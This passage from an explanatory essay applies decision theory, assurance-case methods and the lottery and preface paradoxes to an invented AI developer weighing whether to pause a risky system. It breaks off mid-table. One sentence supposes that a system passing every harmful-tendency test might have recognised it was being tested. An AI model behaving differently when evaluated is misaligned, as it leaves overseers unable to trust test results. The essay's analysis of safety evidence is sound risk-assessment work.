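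A second argument for the same conclusion can raise confidence if it rests on different assumptions. Engineers call the result a two-legged argument. In one of Bloomfield and Littlewood's examples, each leg gives 90% confidence if its assumptions are true, and those assumptions have a 10% chance of being wrong. One leg alone then gives 81% confidence. Two legs give 89.1% if there is a 1% chance that both sets of assumptions are wrong, and 85.5% if that chance is 5%. If the two sets are always wrong together, confidence stays at 81%. These figures are cautious because the calculation adds no extra confidence when both sets of assumptions are true.

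The gain can be much larger when most of the risk comes from the chance that the argument fails. Suppose the invented developer finds a second argument for its accident estimate, also with a 7.8% chance of failure, and either argument is enough on its own. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail is about 0.6%, and expected deaths drop from 791 to about 71. If the second fails half the time when the first does, expected deaths are about 400. Both results keep the risk at 1 in 100 when both arguments fail. That may be too low, since two failures would suggest that the developer has badly misunderstood its system.

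A safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider gave three layers of argument that it would not create a black hole that swallows the Earth. According to several theories, any such black hole would quickly evaporate. If those theories are wrong, the collider's black holes could be dangerous even though those from cosmic rays are harmless, but only if black holes rapidly lose their electric charge, which current physics suggests they would not. If they do, a black hole would either take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will last, or be of a kind that would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praise this structure because each layer covers some of the cases in which the previous ones fail.

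Barrett and colleagues suggest that diverse arguments might also raise the low confidence they found in their cyber case. Strigini (2004), in *Formalism and judgement in assurance cases*, recommends splitting the evidence into separate parallel arguments to protect against hidden flaws, even if together they support no stronger claim than each does alone. He thinks engineers tend instead to combine everything they have collected into one over-complicated case.

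### When good news lowers confidence

Adding another argument, or "leg", to a safety case does not always help. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled a program supported by testing and by verification, a proof that the program matches its specification. The proof is worth little if the specification is wrong, as are the tests if the oracle that judges their results is wrong. Someone who made a mistake in the specification may well have made the same mistake in the oracle. With one set of figures, either leg alone left a doubt of 12%, and both together left 4.5%. Multiplying the two doubts, as if the legs were independent, would have given 1.4%.

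With another set of figures, confidence in the program started at 80.0%, and 10,006 tests without a failure raised it to 99.96%. A successful proof then lowered it to 96.7%. Without the tests, the same proof would have raised confidence from 80.0% to 96.6%.

This happens because a successful proof can also be evidence that the specification is wrong. In this version of the model, a program has only about a 1% chance of being flawless even when the specification is correct, and a flawed program almost never passes. When the specification is wrong, every program is assumed to pass. A pass is therefore far more likely with a wrong specification than with a correct one, and it raises the probability that the specification is wrong from 0.04% to 3.7%. If the specification is wrong, the oracle is probably wrong too, so the 10,006 tests lose most of their value.

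Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether this happens when real experts judge real systems. They admit that some of the figures look unrealistic, and that the effect may partly result from their assumption that every program passes when tested against a wrong specification. The underlying point is still sensible. If the invented system passed every test for harmful tendencies with no borderline results, the developer would have some reason to suspect that the tests were too easy or that the system had recognised them.

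### Is the risk after failure only a guess?

The 1 in 100 in the example is an assumption, and a real developer would struggle to justify any figure in its place. Ord and colleagues admit that "we really have very little idea" what value to use for the LHC. A commenter on the blog post *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events* (2009) objected that a flaw in the reasoning would mean only that nobody had proved the collider safe, not that disaster was certain. That is correct, and it is why the formula needs a separate figure for the risk if the argument fails, but it does not show that this figure is small.

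*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that people who have to make a choice must work with rough expert estimates, because doing nothing also carries risks. But rough estimates can do harm. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, where engineers were worried about seals in cold weather while managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the uncertainty. Strigini notes that people judge probabilities better when they count events than when they reason about abstract chances. It may help to ask how many out of 100 systems with a given fault would cause a disaster within a year, though for a new kind of AI system there may be no cases to count.

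Bounds remove the need to guess the risk if the argument fails, because they cover every possible value. In the table, the chance that the argument fails stays at 7.8%, and only the risk if it fails varies.

| Risk of an accident if the argument fails | Expected deaths from running the system |
|---|---|
| Zero | 9 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 17 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 87 |
| 1 in 100 | 791 |
| 1 in 10 | about 7,800 |
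| Certain | about 78,000 |

The last row is the software engineers' worst case. Bloomfield and colleagues mention a milder one, which corresponds to the row with 87 deaths, in which the expert is sure that the estimate is off by at most a factor of 100. They warn that this assumption is harder to defend.

Ord and colleagues also work backwards from an acceptable level of risk to find how low the chance of disaster would have to be if the safety argument were flawed. They count the destruction of the Earth as 6.5 billion deaths and suppose, for illustration, that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from running the LHC. Even if the chance of a flaw in the argument were only one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume so low a figure without a substantive argument. The LHC's defenders would therefore need to support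 the claim that the chance is this low, though the result does not show that the LHC was too dangerous to run.

The estimate also depends on the guess about the chance of a flaw, and on the chance that the whole method is mistaken. Ord and colleagues consider a case where there is a 90% chance that their own reasoning is wrong and that people should take the report's one in a billion at face value. The 10% chance that their reasoning is right still raises the estimate to about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

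The bounds are too wide for the invented developer to decide whether to pause the system. They run from 9 expected deaths to about 78,000, and pausing would lead to 500 deaths. To narrow the range, the developer would have to study what happens after each claim fails, for example whether someone who got past the misuse filters could reach anything capable of killing a million people.

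## When does a doubt change the decision, and what if it cannot be measured?

The hypothetical developer only needs to know whether to expect more or fewer than 500 deaths from running its system, because 500 patients will die if it pauses. In that comparison, a doubt about a safety claim matters only if it could move the expected number of deaths from one side of 500 to the other.

### The break-even doubt

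An accident would kill one million people, so running the system leads to fewer expected deaths than pausing only if the chance of an accident is below 500 in a million, or 1 in 2,000. The chance is 1 in 100,000 if all four claims are true, which is well below that limit, and 1 in 100 if any is false, which is 20 times the limit. The break-even doubt is the level of doubt at which running and pausing lead to the same number of expected deaths.

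Let d be the chance of argument failure. By the total-risk formula, the expected deaths from running the system are

(1 − d) × 10 + d × 10,000 = 10 + 9,990d.

This equals 500 when d is 490/9,990, or about 4.9%. Below that level running is better, and above it pausing is better.

The developer's actual doubt is between 5% and 8%, depending on how much the four possible failures overlap. The developer has no data on the overlap but does not need any, because pausing is better whenever the doubt is above 4.9%. The verdict in favour of pausing is therefore robust, meaning that it stays the same across every reasonable value of the doubt. However, the margin is thin at the lower end, where a doubt of 5% gives 510 expected deaths from running and 500 from pausing.

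Better support for the weakest claim, the list of hazards, would reverse the decision. If confidence in the list rose from 95% to 99%, the four doubts would add up to at most 4%, and running would lead to at most 410 expected deaths. The decision would again not depend on how much the doubts overlap. Work on the other three claims could not reverse it, because even with perfect tests, filters and access controls, the 5% doubt about the list would by itself be above the break-even level.

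### Which figures does the verdict depend on?

The doubt is only one input to the decision. Sensitivity analysis means changing the inputs to see whether the conclusion changes. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of the models economists use to study climate policy, describes it as the most common method when nobody can assign a particular probability distribution. The table shows the results for the example when one figure is changed at a time and the four claims are treated as independent.

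| Figure | Value in the example | Value at which the options tie |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt about the list of hazards | 5% | 2% |
| Risk of an accident if the argument fails | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 160 |
| Risk of an accident if the argument holds | 1 in 100,000 | none (pausing is better even at zero) |
| Patients who die if the system pauses | 500 | 791 |
| People killed by an accident | 1 million | about 632,000 |

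The risk if the argument fails is the most worrying entry, because the 1 in 100 is only an assumption. At 1 in 200, running the system would lead to at most 409 expected deaths, and the developer should run it. A modest change to this guess would therefore reverse the verdict, although no amount of overlap between the claims would.

Changing one figure at a time can also miss combinations that change the decision. Suppose the doubt about the list is really 3.5% and the risk after failure is 1 in 140. Either change alone leaves pausing the better option, but with both, the expected deaths from running fall to about 464 and running becomes the better option.

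### What is more information worth?

A developer in this position might investigate further before choosing. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* describes the value of information as the benefit of resolving a particular uncertainty before making a choice. If no possible finding would change the choice, the information has no value for that decision.

Suppose the four claims are independent and the developer could learn for certain whether its list of hazards is complete. There is a 95% chance that the list is complete, in which case the developer would run the system and expect 307 deaths. Otherwise it would pause and 500 patients would die. The average is about 316 deaths, so the information would save about 184 lives on average compared with pausing straight away.

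Learning whether the misuse filters work would not change the decision. The developer should pause even if they do, because running would still lead to about 698 expected deaths. Learning that the claims about the tests, the filters and the access controls are all true would lower that to 510, and the developer should still pause. This assumes that the claims fail independently. If they tend to fail together, learning that three of them are true also makes it more likely that the list is complete. In the case of greatest overlap, where three of the five scenarios with an incomplete list each contain one of the other failures, learning that the other three claims are true would cut the chance that the list is incomplete to about 2%, and running would then be better.

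Real checks are imperfect. Suppose reviewers would notice an incomplete list four times out of five and never raise a false alarm. If they found nothing, confidence in the list would rise from 95% to about 99%, which is enough to reverse the verdict. The review would save about 89 lives on average, or more if the developer could fix whatever the reviewers found. But a plan to "raise the claim to 99%" assumes that the reviewers will find nothing, and there is a 4% chance that they will find a gap. Before the review, the average of the two possible confidence levels, weighted by probability, is still 95%.

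### Doubts with no exact number

Now suppose the review finds nothing, but the developer's experts can agree only that the chance of argument failure is between 1% and 6%. The expected number of deaths from running the system is then between 110 and 609, and no verdict holds across the whole range.

One response is to pick a best estimate and act on it. The philosopher John Broome gives this advice about climate policy, telling readers to keep expected value theory and "do your best with probabilities and values". The decision theorist Brian Hill quotes him in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making* (2025) and disagrees. At the midpoint of 3.5%, running the system leads to 360 expected deaths, so a developer who followed Broome's advice would probably run it. The developer would make the same choice whether the 3.5% came from decades of records or from a show of hands.

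An alternative is to keep the whole range of probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains how a set of probabilities can represent someone's beliefs, and compares the set to a committee whose members each have an exact opinion. The person believes whatever all the members agree on, for instance that the chance of failure is at least 1%, and has no settled view where they disagree.

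The best-known motivation is an example by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn contains 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the rest are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Someone who chose by expected value would have to think blue less likely than red to make the first choice, and more likely than red to make the second. No single probability fits both. A set in which the chance of blue runs from zero to two-thirds can make sense of them, if the person is wary of bets whose odds are unknown. (Another explanation is that people suspect anyone who offers them a bet of knowing something they don't.)

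A developer who has a set of probabilities still needs a rule for choosing between options. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* distinguishes two standards. Preferring option A to option B is "objectively rational" if A's expected value is at least as high as B's under every probability in the set, which is what a robust verdict requires. It is "subjectively rational" if A's lowest expected value is at least as high as B's lowest. The first standard is more demanding and often gives no answer, even though the developer still has to run the system or pause it. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes a warning that few decision rules do best whatever the truth turns out to be.

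### Choosing by the worst case

In *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), Gilboa and Schmeidler developed the worst-case standard into a full decision rule. The decision-maker finds each option's lowest expected value across the probabilities in the set, then chooses the option whose lowest value is highest. For the developer, the worst case is 609 expected deaths for running and 500 for pausing, so it should pause.

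They derived the rule from conditions on a person's preferences. The most distinctive condition, uncertainty aversion, requires that someone who is indifferent between two options should like a mixture of them at least as much. For example, if an urn holds only black and white balls in unknown proportions, tossing a coin to decide which colour to bet on gives an even chance of winning. That seems at least as good as either bet alone, and may be better, because the unknown proportions no longer matter.

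The main drawback of the worst-case method is excessive caution. In the example, running the system is the better choice across most of the range from 1% to 6%, but the method uses only the highest value. If the experts could rule out anything above 4.8%, the developer would run the system, but a single expert who insisted on 5% would stop it. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* also finds the worst-case method often too conservative and discusses an alternative based on regret, which is the difference between what a choice achieves and what the best choice would have achieved. If the true doubt is 6%, running leads to 109 more expected deaths than pausing. If it is 1%, pausing leads to 390 more than running. A developer who wants to minimise the largest possible regret would therefore run the system. This rule also depends on the ends of the range, and raising the upper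 end from 6% to 10% would reverse its result.

Caution in this sense can also favour running. If the number of patients who would die during a pause were also uncertain and might be as high as 700, pausing would have a worse worst case than running, and Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule would favour running.

Allowing every possible probability does not solve the problem. Someone who starts with a doubt of "anywhere from 0% to 100%" about the list of hazards will have the same range after a clean review, because evidence cannot change a probability of exactly 0% or 100%. Philosophers call this belief inertia. A slightly narrower starting range does respond to evidence. With the imagined reviewers, a doubt of between 1% and 50% would shrink to between 0.2% and 17%.

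The worst-case rule can also go wrong over a series of decisions. In an example by the philosopher Adam Elga, someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias is offered two bets, one after the other. One loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the other does the reverse. Judged separately, each bet has a worst expected value of −10, so the person refuses both. Accepting both would have guaranteed a gain of 5. Elga concluded that beliefs should have exact probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects his argument, partly because some rules for sets of probabilities forbid refusing both bets, as Elga later acknowledged. The example is still a good reason to judge linked decisions together.

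The value of information also depends on the decision rule. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) recommends stating the rule with any estimate of that value, and also calculating the ordinary value under each probability in the set to check how much the choice of probability matters. For the developer, learning for certain whether its argument holds would save 95 lives on average if the doubt is 1% and about 466 if it is 4.9%. Under the worst-case rule, the figure is 461. If the delay from investigating led to 200 deaths, the investigation could therefore look wasteful at 1% doubt but well worthwhile at 4.9% or under the worst-case rule.

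### Should higher stakes require more confidence?

Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule applies the same set of probabilities to every decision, so a person who knows nothing about an urn must be as cautious with a one-dollar bet as with a billion-dollar one. Hill (2013), in *Confidence and decision*, proposed that the larger the stakes, the more confidence a person needs in a probability judgement before using it in the decision. "Confidence" here means how sure someone is of a probability judgement, such as "the chance of failure is below 6%", not the probability that a safety claim is true.

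In Hill's model, a person has several sets of probabilities, each inside the next. A small set represents many precise judgements, held with little confidence. A larger set represents fewer and vaguer judgements, held with more. The developer's experts might give these ranges:

| Confidence in the range | Chance of argument failure | Expected deaths from running |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.5% | 360 |
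| Medium | 2% to 4.5% | 210 to 460 |
| High | 1% to 6% | 110 to 609 |

If the accident would cost a million pounds instead of a million lives, and pausing would cost 500 pounds, the expected costs would be the same numbers in pounds. For a decision this small, the developer could reasonably rely on the medium range, and since all of it lies below 500, the developer should run the system. With a million lives at stake, it should rely only on the high-confidence range, which includes values above 500. Hill's approach then favours pausing if it is combined with the worst-case rule, but does not settle the choice if it is combined with a rule that requires every probability in the set to agree.

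Climate scientists already report their findings in a similar way. The slides for Hill's 2025 talk show the official estimates of how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. The warming is likely to be between 2.5 and 4°C (high confidence) and very likely to be below 5°C (medium confidence).

Hill (2019), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, argues that the approach separates beliefs from values. Experts supply the ranges, and policymakers decide how much confidence a decision of a given importance requires. This separation is hard to maintain with a single range, because if an expert reports "1% to 6%", nobody can tell whether the width reflects ignorance or caution. The experts' task is also fairly easy, because they only have to rank their judgements by confidence, not put a number on each level.

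The drawback is that someone must set the required confidence level, and in the example the decision depends on whether they choose medium or high. Hill's principle implies that a decision about lives should use a wider range than one about money, but not how much wider. A developer that profits from running its system has an obvious interest in setting the level low, and this is a reason to let somebody else set it.

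### Should anyone use these numbers at all?

All these rules need numbers, even if only the ends of a range. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. A forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar past events, as car insurers do, or by using a reliable theory, as astronomers partly can for asteroid impacts. For extinction caused by AI, forecasters have neither, so they must rely on personal judgement. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of this risk by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. The median among forecasters with strong track records was 0.38%.

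Track records do not show whom to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never reports anything below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other is better. They also point out that no model can estimate the probability that it is wrong, or how large the risk is if it is wrong. The invented developer's 5% and 1 in 100 are judgements about these two things. But Narayanan and Kapoor object to using such forecasts in public policy, where a government must justify restricting people's freedom, and they accept that forecasts may help companies make their own decisions.

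Researchers who favour measuring AI risk acknowledge some of the same difficulties. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that nuclear and aerospace engineers can usually specify in advance how a system might fail, whereas a general-purpose AI system in an open-ended environment can fail in ways nobody has listed. The European Union's code of practice calls for "state of the art" risk modelling from developers, but there is no agreement on what that is. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) argues that governance cannot rest on probabilistic risk assessment alone and that policymakers should not treat its own findings as an upper limit on the risk.

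Policymakers still receive numerical estimates of risks that cannot be measured. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, respondents gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. The examples of a catastrophe included both more than a million deaths and more than $100 billion in financial losses, so the 10% can't be used directly to calculate expected deaths. The estimates are also hard to combine. If 18 risks each had exactly a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%, but if they all happened together or not at all, it would be 10%.

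Some safety engineers would not assign probabilities. Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, mark each claim as true, false or uncertain, and call a claim true only when strong knowledge supports it. If a claim that the argument needs is uncertain, so is the top claim, and nobody should accept the argument yet. They warn against even a sensitivity analysis with probabilities, because it may suggest more precision than the knowledge supports. Under this method, the developer would not run its system until it had strong evidence for the list of hazards. But the method does not distinguish a small remaining doubt from a large one, and it does not take the 500 patients into account. It also needs a cut-off for "strong" knowledge, and setting one still requires a judgement about how much doubt is too much.

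*a case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that people who reject numerical estimates still rely on estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and that governments should choose policies that suit a range of estimates. The reply asks how much the risk would increase and which range they mean. Words like "negligible" leave the answers unclear because readers interpret them differently.

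Stating numbers also makes mistakes easier to find, as one of the reply's own examples happens to show. In it, someone puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to a severe AI-enabled cyberattack, and would raise the extinction risk to one in 1,000 if the attack happened. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of a one in 1,000 risk is already one in 100,000, ten times the total this person started with. Nobody could have caught the error if the person had called all three risks "very unlikely".

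The reply is right that declining to give a number does not avoid the decision. If the developer runs its system and accepts the other figures in the example, it is acting as if its doubt were below 4.9%. This does not show that it believes any particular figure, since it might be following a rule other than expected value, and Ellsberg's urn shows that a series of choices need not fit any single probability. But the patients and the million people at risk can reasonably ask why the developer acted as if its doubt were that low.

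Whether an unreliable estimate is good enough depends on the break-even point. A precaution that is worthwhile at any extinction risk above 0.01% would be justified on most of the estimates in the 2022 tournament, even though they differ enormously. AI experts would be divided over a precaution that is worthwhile only above 5%, and at least three-quarters of the forecasters with strong track records would reject it. Narayanan and Kapoor advise choosing policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. A reader commenting on their essay asked whether those policies should not also do good if the risk is high. A policy is a robust choice only if it does good in both cases. When no available policy does, governments have to rely on a judgement about the probabilities, whether or not they write it down.

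## Should claims be accepted one at a time or the conclusion judged as a whole?

Reviewers in organizations usually check each claim, accept it if the evidence seems strong enough, and then reason as if it were true, rather than carrying percentages through the whole argument. Suppose the invented developer accepts any claim in which it has at least 95% confidence. All four of its claims pass, so it puts the chance of an accident at 1 in 100,000 and runs the system. But if the claims are independent, its confidence that all four are true is only 92.2%. That is below the 95% it required of each claim, and with that much doubt it should pause.

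The rule is attractive because it needs very little bookkeeping. Makinson (2012), in *Logical Questions behind the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes*, calls it "quick and dirty" and accepts that people without the time or data for calculation may need something like it. But he thinks it foolhardy when people could use finer degrees of confidence. The rule also gives no guidance on when to stop combining accepted claims.

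### The lottery and the preface

A higher threshold would not solve the problem, as the philosopher Henry Kyburg showed with his lottery paradox, first presented in 1959. The paradox involves a fair lottery with, say, a million tickets and one winner.

1. It is rational to accept any statement whose probability is high enough, say 99%.
2. Each ticket has a 99.9999% chance of losing, so it is rational to accept that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on.
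3. If it is rational to accept each of two statements, it is rational to accept their conjunction, the statement that both are true.
4. By repeating step 3, we reach the conclusion that it is rational to accept that every ticket will lose.
5. But it is also rational to accept that one ticket will win.

The last two steps contradict each other. A large enough lottery produces the same contradiction for any threshold short of certainty. For a threshold of 95%, 20 tickets are enough.

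Makinson published the preface paradox in 1965 without knowing of Kyburg's work. The paradox does not require exact probabilities.

1. An author has good grounds for every statement in her book, so it is rational for her to accept each one.
2. Experience tells her that long books contain mistakes, so it is rational for her to accept, as she writes in the preface, that at least one statement is false.
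3. If she may combine the statements she accepts, it is rational for her to accept that the whole book is true.
4. She then accepts both that the book contains a mistake and that it does not.

Makinson concluded that the author is rational even though her beliefs are inconsistent.

A long safety case is much like the book. If a developer is 99% confident in each of 110 independent items of evidence, roughly the average number in published cases, it should be only 33% confident that all of them are sound. It therefore has good reason to accept each item even though it should expect at least one to be wrong.

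### Which premise should go?

The main replies to the paradoxes each give up a different premise, and they lead the invented developer to different conclusions.

| Reply | Premise given up | Result for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Accept each statement, but do not automatically combine them | Conjunction | It may accept each of the four claims without accepting that all four are true |
| Raise the threshold as the number of statements grows | A fixed threshold | Each claim needs 98.75% confidence, and the list of hazards fails |
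| Keep the probabilities and accept nothing | Acceptance | It works with 92.2% |

Kyburg gave up conjunction, the rule that anyone who accepts each of several claims must also accept them all together. This removes the contradiction, but a safety argument has to combine claims. Makinson therefore keeps conjunction as a "lossy" rule. Each use may lower confidence, but never by more than the sum of the doubts about the claims being combined. People can use the rule safely if they use it sparingly and start with claims they are much more confident in than the conclusion requires.

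Other familiar rules have no such limit. In ordinary logic, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when we add another, but when a conclusion is only probable, one more fact can reduce its probability from near certainty to zero. For example, the misuse filters may work 99% of the time but never against someone who has stolen an administrator's password.

The second reply, raising the threshold, uses the same arithmetic. Four claims with a doubt of at most 1.25% each guarantee 95% confidence in all four. In the lottery, 95% confidence that every ticket will lose would require a doubt of at most one in 20 million about each ticket, and the actual doubt is much greater. The drawback is that whether a claim is accepted now depends on how many claims the argument contains. The claim about the filters, at 99%, would be accepted in an argument with four claims but not in one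 with forty. That seems right for a safety case, but reviewers must then look at the whole argument before they can accept any part of it.

In a stricter version of the third reply, people accept only what is certain. Kyburg objected that this would leave us with almost no beliefs about the world. Suspending judgement can also do harm. Makinson imagines someone who watches a friend spend far too much on lottery tickets and keeps quiet because one of the tickets might win. Keeping the probabilities avoids both problems, since a 99.9999% chance of losing is reason enough to speak up.

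### Should the threshold depend on the stakes?

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that nobody can set a threshold for accepting a hypothesis without making a value judgement. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never verifies one completely, so they must decide whether the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk. We would want far more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

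The break-even doubt quantifies his point. If an accident would kill a million people, the developer needs about 95.1% confidence that all four claims are true before it should run the system. If an accident would kill ten million, it needs about 99.6%. If an accident would kill 10,000, it should run the system at any level of confidence, because even a failed argument would mean only 100 expected deaths. These thresholds apply to the four claims together, so a developer that applied them to each claim separately would be too lenient.

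Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that the stakes matter but concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. He argued that they should instead report probabilities and let each user decide how to act on them, because one hypothesis can guide many decisions. For example, tests might justify enough confidence that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus to inoculate pet monkeys but not children, so neither accepting nor rejecting the hypothesis would suit both uses. Applying the strictest standard everywhere would be too strict for every less serious use.

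Rudner had anticipated this reply. He said that a scientist who reports a probability of 99% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 99%, and must again have decided that the evidence was strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he admitted that his view needs a satisfactory theory of probability, that it would be hard to put into practice, and that it does not look much like science as we know it. Physics books, for example, list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving a degree of confidence.

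Philosophers still disagree about this exchange. Henschen (2021) argues in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* that Rudner's defenders have refuted neither Jeffrey nor Isaac Levi, who objected that Rudner's argument blurs the distinction between deciding what to believe and deciding how to act. Another reply, described in the survey *Inductive Risk*, is that scientists can accept a hypothesis with qualifications, such as a statement of the uncertainty or of the conditions under which it holds.

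Jeffrey's view is more useful for safety claims. The engineers who test a filter cannot foresee every decision that will rely on their result. If they report a probability, later users can judge whether it is high enough for their own decisions, which they cannot do if they know only that the claim was accepted. Levi's distinction also helps, because the developer has to choose an action but need not settle on a belief. The developer can pause the system while thinking there is a 92% chance that all four claims are true. Rudner is still right that values affect the work before the final decision. An engineer who writes "99%" has decided to stop checking, and would probably have checked for longer if more lives had depended on the answer.

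### A review in two stages

Assurance 2.0 uses both acceptance and probability. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) ask reviewers to decide first, yes or no, whether an argument is sound, and to estimate confidence only if it is. Reviewers finish with a "sentencing statement" that sets out their understanding of the system, their assessment of the case and their decision on whether to deploy.

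In the first stage, reviewers check that the subclaims at each step guarantee the claim above them, and that the evidence at the bottom has enough weight, meaning how much it changed their confidence. One measure of weight, from the economist John Maynard Keynes, is the logarithm of the ratio of confidence after seeing the evidence to confidence before. If the evidence raises a reviewer's confidence from 50% to 90%, the measure is about 0.26, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider lukewarm. If the reviewer's confidence was already 95% and stays there, the measure is zero. The claim would pass a simple 95% threshold, but it would fail here because the evidence has no weight.

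Under measures of weight, evidence can strongly support a combined claim while giving no support to part of it. For example, learning that a playing card is an ace raises the probability that it is the ace of hearts from 1 in 52 to 1 in 4, but leaves the probability that it is red at one half. For this reason, Bloomfield and Rushby require support for every part of the claim.

Reviewers also look for "defeaters", which are specific objections to some part of the case. Until someone refutes a defeater, the claim it challenges counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it. If the objection is correct, the developers must repair the argument, and perhaps the system, unless the flaw is insignificant. The argument passes if it is "indefeasible", meaning that the reviewers are confident that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision.

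The first stage should keep plainly worthless claims out of the calculation and reveal missing claims, which purely numerical methods can overlook. Searching for defeaters also makes reviewers less likely to notice only the evidence that favours release.

The procedure can also hide objections that reviewers cannot settle. They may know, for example, that a system can tolerate two faults but not whether a third will ever occur. They can accept such an objection as a "residual doubt" (a concern, not a probability), which they then usually leave out of both stages. To do so, they must show that its likelihood, combined with its worst consequences, is below some threshold. If they apply this test only to one doubt at a time, they repeat the mistake in the lottery. Thirty objections, each with a 0.2% chance of being fatal to the argument, could add up to 6%, which is more than the invented developer's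 break-even doubt, so the total needs a limit too. Barrett and colleagues add a category for doubts about the world outside the developer's control, and mention monitoring after release as one way to manage them.

The confidence figure can also leave out the chance that reviewers were wrong to call the argument sound. Bloomfield and Rushby originally justified multiplying confidences by saying that every claim in a sound case must be true, so assessors judge each claim assuming the others hold. The resulting figure depends on the reviewers being right that the argument is sound. If they pass an unsound argument one time in 20, a calculated confidence of 92.2% could be as low as 87.6%.

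A more serious difficulty is that Bloomfield and Rushby give little weight to the absolute size of these figures. They use them to compare arguments and to decide where cheaper evidence would be good enough. The hypothetical developer needs the absolute size, because its decision depends on whether its doubt is above or below 4.9%. Reviewers also need it in the first stage. A 5% doubt about the list of hazards is large enough to change the decision, so the argument is not indefeasible, but reviewers would discover this only by doing a calculation that the procedure postpones. A rough calculation at the start would solve this problem. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes checking whether the case has the right top claim among the ways of handling uncertainty in Assurance 2.0. Reviewers can do this too, and a developer that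 cannot show that its list of hazards is complete might have to make a weaker claim.

### When reviewers vote

A panel can reach contradictory verdicts even if every member is consistent. Suppose a safety argument depends on two claims, that the misuse filters work and that the access controls hold, and three reviewers vote on each claim.

| | Filters work | Access controls hold | Both claims are true |
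|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer B | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | **No** |

Legal scholars noticed this pattern in courts with several judges and called it the doctrinal paradox. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call the general problem the discursive dilemma, and prove that it does not depend on majority voting. They set three conditions for a procedure that turns individual judgements into collective ones:

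- **Universal domain.** It works for any combination of judgements, provided that each member's own judgements are complete and consistent.
- **Anonymity.** It gives every member the same weight.
- **Systematicity.** It treats every statement in the same way, so two statements that the same people accept get the same verdict.

No procedure can meet all three and always give verdicts that are complete, consistent and closed under logic (the panel accepts whatever follows from the statements it accepts).

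For three reviewers, the table is enough for a proof. Anonymity and systematicity together imply that the verdict on a statement can depend only on how many reviewers accept it. Exactly two reviewers accept each of three statements: that the filters work, that the access controls hold, and that these two claims are not both true. The panel must therefore accept all three statements or reject all three. Accepting them all is a contradiction. Rejecting them all is also a contradiction, because a panel that rejects the third statement must accept that both claims are true, including the claim that the filters work, which it has rejected.

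Panels can avoid inconsistent verdicts, but they have to give something up. The reviewers may discuss the claims until their views are close enough that the inconsistency does not arise, or they may let a chair decide. The panel may also demand a larger majority and leave some questions open. With k statements to vote on, the verdicts are sure to be consistent if more than (k − 1)/k of the panel supports each accepted statement. Fewer than one in k members then reject any given accepted statement, so at least one member accepts them all, and that member is consistent. A vote on four safety claims and the top claim would therefore need a majority of more than 80%. This is the same remedy as raising the threshold with the number of claims. If the burden of proof is on the developer, an open question means that the system does not run, and in the invented example 500 lives are lost as a result.

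Most panels will want a definite answer, and then they can either vote on the claims and draw the conclusion from the results, or vote only on the conclusion. Alabert and Farré (2018), in *The doctrinal paradox*, show that when an argument needs every claim, a vote on the claims approves everything that a vote on the conclusion would approve, and sometimes more. Voting on the claims therefore leads to more false approvals, and voting on the conclusion to more false rejections. Applying their model to three reviewers, who each judge each claim correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, gives these error rates:

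| Error | Voting on the claims | Voting on the conclusion |
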